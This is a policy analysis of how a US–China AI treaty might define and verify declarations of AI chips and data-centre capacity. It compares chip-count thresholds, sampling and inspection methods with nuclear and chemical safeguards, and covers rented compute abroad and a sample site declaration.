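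Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. To look for omissions, any member can request a "challenge inspection" at any location on another member's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The inspected state can't refuse, and the Convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. These inspections are the main tool against hidden sites, but no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating.

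### Thousands of chips under one controller

AI proposals also generally start from chips rather than from membership of a national programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, focuses on "large-scale" computing. It defines a large-scale cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips under a single entity's control, even if the chips are in many locations. Large-scale use means the amount of computing that thousands of such chips could do over several months.

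Companies would declare the large clusters they own and those they use. If a private developer trained a model on China Mobile's chips, China Mobile would declare the chips and the developer would declare the training run. Reporting by users could also help cover computing done abroad, because the Chinese government could require ByteDance to declare what it did on chips it rented in Malaysia. But Baker and colleagues also want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute, since the host could misuse the compute or rent it to others.

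The definition leaves the exact threshold to policymakers. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 H100s (2 EFLOPS) or 9,000 (9 EFLOPS). The researchers add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical, because developers of the most advanced models were already near that scale in early 2025. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the VNET campus in Ulanqab would count but Envision's would not, by Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's campuses in Horinger and Wuhu would each be too small, but together they have about 134,000, so they would count if Huawei controlled both.

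Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two checks. Inspectors must establish that nobody is making large-scale undeclared use of declared clusters, and that there are no undeclared clusters, whether inside known data centres or elsewhere. A state could stay just below the limit on each check and still exceed it overall, so the researchers suggest a safety margin. If the limit were 4,000 chips, for example, inspectors could use 2,000 for each check.

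They propose six largely independent sources of evidence for finding violations: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three need technology that engineers have yet to build or test properly. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a hidden cluster and how loyal those people are.

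Declarations of use would be far more sensitive than declarations of ownership, because they would include model weights, data and code. The researchers want companies to submit these through systems that release only the result of a check. For ownership declarations, they note that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Giving another government the addresses of AI data centres seems modest by comparison.

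### Sixteen chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much lower threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction on the current path. Their draft would prohibit anyone from keeping a "covered chip cluster", meaning more than 16 H100-equivalents together, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Installed in servers, they draw about 20 kW, as much as eight standard racks. MIIT's yearly survey could therefore miss a room with twelve times the limit.

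The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would have banned it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly uses limits on training compute as a substitute for safety rules that researchers can't yet define well.

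The limit of 16 chips fits the ban better than the monitoring threshold. At 40 per cent of their rated FP16 speed, 16 H100s would need:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or five years.

But they could complete 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a company could use chips that inspectors never saw to do a run that required approval.

Scher and colleagues reject relying on owners to submit their chips voluntarily, because some would refuse and neither the United States nor China would trust the other to have submitted everything. Governments would instead have to find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The two countries would initially make up the council governing the agreement.

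The researchers also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. If they are right, even small errors in China's national count matter. The gap between the two official counts for June 2026 equals about 217,000 H100s, more than 13,000 times the draft's limit.

Neither proposal's definition depends on a national network. The table applies both definitions to some of the earlier Chinese cases and to a new one, a shared building where 100 companies each keep 100 of their own H100s.

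| Case | Thousands of chips under one controller (Baker and colleagues) | More than 16 H100-equivalents together (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou node, about 100,000 cards | Included | Included |
| Private unconnected cluster, 10,000 H100s | Included | Included |
| Drug company's basement, 160 H100s | Excluded | Included |
| Shared building, 100 owners with 100 H100s each | Probably excluded | Included |

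The shared building has as many chips as the private cluster, but no single tenant controls thousands of them. If the tenants later combined their chips for one training run, they would cross the threshold even though the servers had not moved.

### How chips differ from uranium and chemicals

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. Only a few companies can manufacture them, so inspectors could compare factory output with declared stocks. For China, that comparison would start with a large error, because ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents. A chip treaty could probably track new chips much better than existing ones.

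The sheer number of chips is less of an obstacle than it seems. China's official total for September 2026 is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s, but inspectors don't have to check them all. INFCIRC/153 already provides for random sampling. If a site declared 20,000 chips and 1 per cent of them were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of noticing:

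1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Sampling doesn't help find a site that isn't on the list, though. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium or plutonium in dust and soil, sometimes years after the work has stopped. Chips leave no comparable trace, and they use no power when switched off. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a van can carry several. Plutonium is also easy to carry (the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb), but it is radioactive, so a state could probably hide stored chips more easily than stored plutonium. Hiding 10,000 H100s would be harder while they were running, since the servers alone draw about 12.5 megawatts.

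A factory also has to have a chemical on site to use it, whereas a developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in another country. Uranium needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice, but the operator of an AI cluster can switch it from answering users to training a model by changing the software. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, suggests that inspectors may need access to code as well as to data centres. A large training run still takes months, so inspectors would have some time to discover it.

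Thresholds for chips would also go out of date faster than those for nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1972, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years 16 H100s could do what takes 432 today. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips. The Additional Protocol offers a partial solution, because the IAEA's board can change its lists of activities and equipment on expert advice without renegotiating the whole text. The changes take effect after four months. A treaty with a similar procedure for chip thresholds could keep up with technical progress, but governments would have to accept in advance that it might later cover data centres that were originally exempt.

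## Which definition a declaration regime would need

Treaty drafters need to know what the declaration is for before they can choose a sensible threshold. Governments might want a general picture of each other's capacity, notice of large training runs, or a limit on the total number of AI chips.

### Three purposes

| Purpose | Definition that would be enough |
|---|---|
| General transparency | Facilities in the official registers, counted the same way every year |
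| Notice of large training runs | Clusters above about 750 H100-equivalents, including linked sites and machines rented abroad, with the runs planned on them |
| Limit on total AI chips | All AI chips in the country, in use or in storage, with only a small national exemption |

If the goal is general transparency, the small server rooms missing from MIIT's register would hardly matter. Even a total for the hubs would be informative if Beijing also published the list of facilities and the numerical precision used to calculate it. The main danger is an unannounced change of method. Such a change probably explains much of the eightfold rise in the hubs' reported capacity during 2025.

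A treaty on training runs can also ignore small rooms, but it must cover private clusters and runs spread over several sites. A new American export rule offers a model for handling multi-site runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts chip supplies to overseas data centres that provide a lot of compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), at one data centre or across "linked" ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, says linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

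TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800, at FP16. At 8-bit precision it is twice as fast with half the bits, so the score is the same, and a state could not double its total by switching between the two. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these chips would reach the EU's 10^25-operation threshold in:

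10^25 ÷ (750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 34 million seconds, or 13 months.

Few developers would want to wait that long for a model, so a treaty with the same limit would cover most runs of that size.

A limit on total chips needs the widest boundary. Idle and stored chips count, because their owners could switch them on later. Small rooms matter too, because a thousand rooms with 190 H100s each would provide about 188 EFLOPS, or 7 per cent of the official national total for September 2026. A limit also gives owners a much stronger reason to keep chips outside the boundary than a purely informative declaration does.

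### Why the boundary should follow the chips

The second and third purposes require a declaration that rules out hidden capacity. The argument against using China's network for this has three premises:

1. The declaration must cover any capacity that could break the rule.
2. An administrative or commercial decision can change a site's hub status, connection or ownership without moving a chip.
3. A boundary based on these can therefore shrink while capacity stays the same.

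If the premises hold, the state should have to declare AI chips above a size threshold that are on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. Each entry would still record the site's hub, platform, registration and owner, but none of these would determine whether the site had to be declared.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from much the same first premise, that capacity must be under a control regime wherever there is enough of it to violate an agreement. Under their proposal, states would declare most existing chips when they join, and inspectors would then look for the rest. The premise is hard to dispute for a limit on chips, but it doesn't supply a threshold. Taken literally, it might cover gaming cards, if enough of them together could train a prohibited model. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. They expect better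 algorithms, and training methods that work over slow connections, to reduce the size of facility that matters. Negotiators would have to decide how much risk to accept below the threshold.

The second premise clearly holds for connection and ownership, because a supplier can leave a voluntary platform and a company can sell its chips and lease them back the same day. It holds for hubs only if the treaty refers to "the national hubs" and lets Beijing decide what they are. Including a map in the treaty would fix the boundary, so owners would have to move chips or build elsewhere to get outside it. But a map of the hubs would leave out the 202 EFLOPS that were already outside them at the end of 2025.

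The second premise leaves out registration because companies can't avoid registering so easily. But a government could still shrink its registers by raising the size threshold or classifying more sites as secret.

The third premise is only that the boundary can shrink. There is no public evidence that Beijing has ever disconnected a data centre from a platform to hide it. But the monitored share of national capacity fell between March and August 2026, probably because new data centres were slow to connect. A foreign government could not tell such delay from concealment, so monitoring would be a poor boundary even if China acted in good faith.

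The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a treaty could count buildings or megawatts instead of chips. Power is easier to observe from outside, but The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a technology site's view that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. Power is therefore more useful for checking a declaration than as the unit of measurement.

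A boundary based on chips also has weaknesses. Companies could split their chips among sites that each fall below the threshold, so the threshold should apply to a company's total as well as to each site. Chip makers could design products that fall just outside the definition of an AI chip, so the parties would need to update the definition. Owners could also ship chips abroad. This would reduce China's actual capacity, so its declared total should fall too, as long as the receiving country's total rises.

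A threshold of 200 H100-equivalents would be a practical starting point for a limit on chips. MIIT's survey begins at close to that size, so Chinese authorities already ask sites of that size for data.

### The case for declaring the network

A negotiator could accept this argument and still prefer to begin with the network, because its data already exist and, in Xiamen, include daily lists of individual cards. Officials could probably prepare a declaration from such records in months, while a full national count of chips might take years.

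The Chinese government could also vouch for a network declaration with more confidence than for a declaration of every AI chip in the country. If it promised to declare every chip and inspectors then found 5,000 undeclared ones in a private building, the government would be in breach even if no official had known about them. The United States would probably suspect deliberate cheating. An accurate declaration of the network alone might therefore build more trust than a nationwide declaration with many honest mistakes.

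Intrusion would also be limited, because companies that rent out machines through a platform already share information about them. In-house training clusters, by contrast, hold model weights and code that developers guard closely. American developers would be as reluctant as Chinese ones to admit the other country's inspectors.

Coverage could then grow in stages, as it did in nuclear safeguards. A first declaration that listed 1,450 EFLOPS of compute site by site would give the US government far more information than China provides today.

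These are good reasons to use the platforms' data, but they don't justify using the platforms as the boundary. The first stage would miss many in-house training clusters and many of the newest machines, which matter most for frontier AI. Owners could also avoid declaring machines by keeping them off the platforms. The later stages might never happen. More than 35 years after taking effect, China's nuclear agreement still relies on a list that China draws up.

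Staging the declaration by size would be better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. China has already counted 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips, though many of those chips are slower than an H100. Both governments could start by declaring all sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents on their territory, whether private or state-owned, and later lower the threshold to 1,000 and then to 200.

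The later stages would be harder to check. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and visits. Deliberate concealment is a problem at every stage, since Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

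### Sovereignty, secrecy and military sites

China's foreign ministry called the American rule on rented compute "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. It was objecting to Washington deciding who may use machines in third countries. A territorial declaration should be easier for China to accept, because each state would report on machines in its own country. Foreign inspectors would still have to enter private buildings, but China already accepts this in its chemical industry.

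Some of the information is sensitive. A list of sites could help a military planner choose targets, although the largest campuses are visible from space and Epoch AI publishes estimates for several of them. Listing chip models may be a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia B300s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Declaring such chips could provide evidence for an American smuggling case, so their owners would have a strong reason to leave them out.

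The treaty could forbid governments from using declarations to enforce export controls, at least for chips already in China when it took effect. An American president might struggle to persuade Congress to approve that. Without a protection like this, though, China's first declaration would probably omit several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

Neither side is likely to let the other count the chips on its military bases. The two presidents' November agreement on military AI doesn't help much, because neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A treaty could let each state report its military chips as a single number, without locations, and set a ceiling on that number. If the ceiling were 50,000 H100-equivalents, a state with more military chips than that would have to put the excess at listed sites.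 Inspectors could roughly check compliance by subtracting the listed chips from the total that the state had made and imported. This might work for new chips, but estimates of the chips already in China are too uncertain to enforce a ceiling on them.

### Records, small owners and the American side

China can't declare chips that its officials don't know about, and the two official counts for June 2026 differ by 215 EFLOPS. A treaty could allow for this by treating the first declaration as provisional and letting states correct it for a year without penalty. The corrections would be useful evidence, because it would be reassuring if Chinese officials, rather than inspectors, found and reported the omissions. A narrower definition would remove the embarrassment of these omissions but leave the chips unaccounted for.

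The burden on small owners would be modest. A drug company with 160 H100s in its basement would be below the threshold. If it had ten such sites, it would file one form listing ten addresses, and its invoices should contain most of the required information.

Shared buildings are harder to handle, because 100 customers might each have 100 chips there. In guidance on an earlier export programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips and use them, and it told the chip owner to apply. A declaration regime could require reports from more than one of these parties. The building's operator would report the total number of AI chips on site, and each chip owner would report its own, so inspectors could check whether the owners' figures add up to the operator's total.

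American negotiators would have another reason to reject a definition based on China's network because the United States has no equivalent. Such a definition would require China to declare most of its capacity and the United States to declare nothing. The negotiators could invent an American counterpart, such as government supercomputers, but this would leave out the private companies that own most American AI chips. A definition based on chips would apply to both countries in the same words.

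It would still require the United States to disclose more than China, because the United States has more chips. According to CBS News, President Trump said in September that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", and he put the American lead at a year or more. American reluctance could therefore be as serious an obstacle as Chinese secrecy.

The United States would also need new domestic reporting rules, since it seems to have no general register of AI chips. According to Katten, its new export rule exempts American companies from the licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, but requires them to report monthly. The US government could therefore soon have more information about these companies' chips in Malaysia than about those at home.

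### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

In early 2026 ByteDance was planning to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The chips would fill 500 racks, each rated at about 180 PFLOPS at FP16, for a total of about 90 EFLOPS, or the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s. Aolani Cloud, which has a Cayman Islands holding company, would own and run them. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

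Several governments could claim some authority over this cluster. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research that separates three levels of "compute sovereignty": the territory where the machines are, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. For this cluster, those are Malaysia, the Cayman Islands and the United States, and the user's nationality adds China. If all four countries declared the chips, the cluster's 90 EFLOPS would be counted as 360.

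The simplest solution is for Malaysia to declare the chips, because inspectors would have to go there to count them. China would declare ByteDance's use of them in a separate list that refers to Malaysia's entry for the site and doesn't count toward China's total. The world total would then include the 90 EFLOPS only once, and under a treaty on training runs, China would still be responsible for telling other governments what ByteDance was doing.

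*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that under the nationality principle in international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over its companies' conduct abroad. This gives China a basis for claiming jurisdiction over Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. The treaty would therefore need to specify that the state where chips are located declares the chips, while the state whose companies use them declares that use. Otherwise, Malaysia and China could both count the same machines in Malaysia as "under its jurisdiction".

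Under this rule, nobody would declare the chips if Malaysia hadn't joined the treaty. China could then include the 90 EFLOPS in its own total, marked as capacity in a non-member state, until Malaysia joined. Without this fallback, a limit on chips would encourage companies to rent from countries outside the treaty. The same order could apply to a data centre that a Chinese state company owned and ran abroad, with the host declaring it if the host is a member and China declaring it otherwise. Inspectors would still need the host's permission to visit.

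Finding out who uses the chips may be harder than counting them. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data centre in Johor. In that account, the landlord, the operator and the user are three different companies. An analyst said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the machines. Operators may not know either. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not give them.

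Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. But the requirement would cover only GPUs under American export controls, so it could miss a cluster of Huawei chips. According to The Straits Times, the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. The Chinese government can ask a company like Alibaba which data centres it uses. If China listed a large cluster in Johor that Malaysia had not, or Malaysia listed one whose user was unknown, inspectors would know which cluster to ask about first.

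Chips also move between countries. Malaysia's trade minister said that some tenants had rented space in data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. The Decoder mentions a report that DeepSeek trained models on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips brought into China from data centres in south-east Asia. If declarations included serial numbers, a chip should leave one country's list when it joins another's. Comparing the lists would then show which chips had been counted twice and which had gone missing from both.

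The list of use abroad could matter more than the chip list for a treaty on training runs. Data-centre professionals told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train models abroad and run the finished models at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026). The new American rule may reduce training abroad, since it gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad a few days before the rule's release, in case restrictions tightened.

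An outside check on China's list may already exist. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August the American agency that later issued the rule was listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely.

### A sample site entry

The entry below is for a hypothetical site in Inner Mongolia, where a private AI developer has 30 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems. Each has 384 chips, provides about 0.3 EFLOPS and draws about 560 kW. The developer uses 20 systems itself and rents out the other ten. A state platform can schedule two of those ten.

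| Field | Entry | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible state | China | Location of the site |
| Location | Coordinates and a map of two buildings | Satellite images, building plans, a visit |
| Date of count | Last day of the quarter | Delivery records, dated photographs |
| Installed chips | 11,520 Ascend 910C, with serial numbers | Random sample on site, Huawei's sales records |
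| Stored chips | 96 of the same model | Count on site, repair and delivery records |
| Capacity | 9 EFLOPS at FP16, or 144 million TPP | Calculation from an agreed table of chip ratings |
| Power for computing equipment | Up to 16.8 MW | Meters, electricity bills, substation size |
| Building owner | Private landlord | Property and company records, lease |
| Chip owner | Private AI developer | Invoices, loan and leasing contracts |
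| Users | Developer, 20 systems; cloud customers, 10 | Contracts, the customers' own declarations |
| Hub | Inner Mongolia, outside the starting zones | Official map |
| Platform | 3 EFLOPS monitored, 0.6 schedulable | Platform records |
| Registration | Project filing, energy review, MIIT register | Copies of the three records |
| Planned additions | Ten systems next year, counted as zero for now | Filings, orders, new power equipment |

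Building plans matter because a correct count in one hall doesn't rule out chips in another. Nuclear inspectors already compare a facility's design with the finished building. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks of data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters. They also suggest examining the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, which could help inspectors find sites missing from the declaration.

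*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If the meters for this site's computing equipment showed 22.4 MW instead of 16.8 MW, the extra 5.6 MW would be enough to run ten undeclared systems. A reading below 16.8 MW would not rule out undeclared systems, because they might have been running while some of the declared ones were idle.

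Huawei is a Chinese company, so American inspectors might not trust its sales records. For imported chips, the United States could use its own records. Its January 2026 export rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps the number of certain chips that companies can ship to China and Macau at half the number they ship to American customers. Exporters therefore have to keep a count, though it would not include smuggled chips.

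The fields for owners and users would be the hardest to verify, because they rely on contracts that companies can change or conceal. Mistakes in those fields would matter for a treaty on training runs but would not affect the chip count. If Beijing removed the site from its platform the next day, the monitored and schedulable figures would fall to zero, but China would still have to declare 9 EFLOPS.
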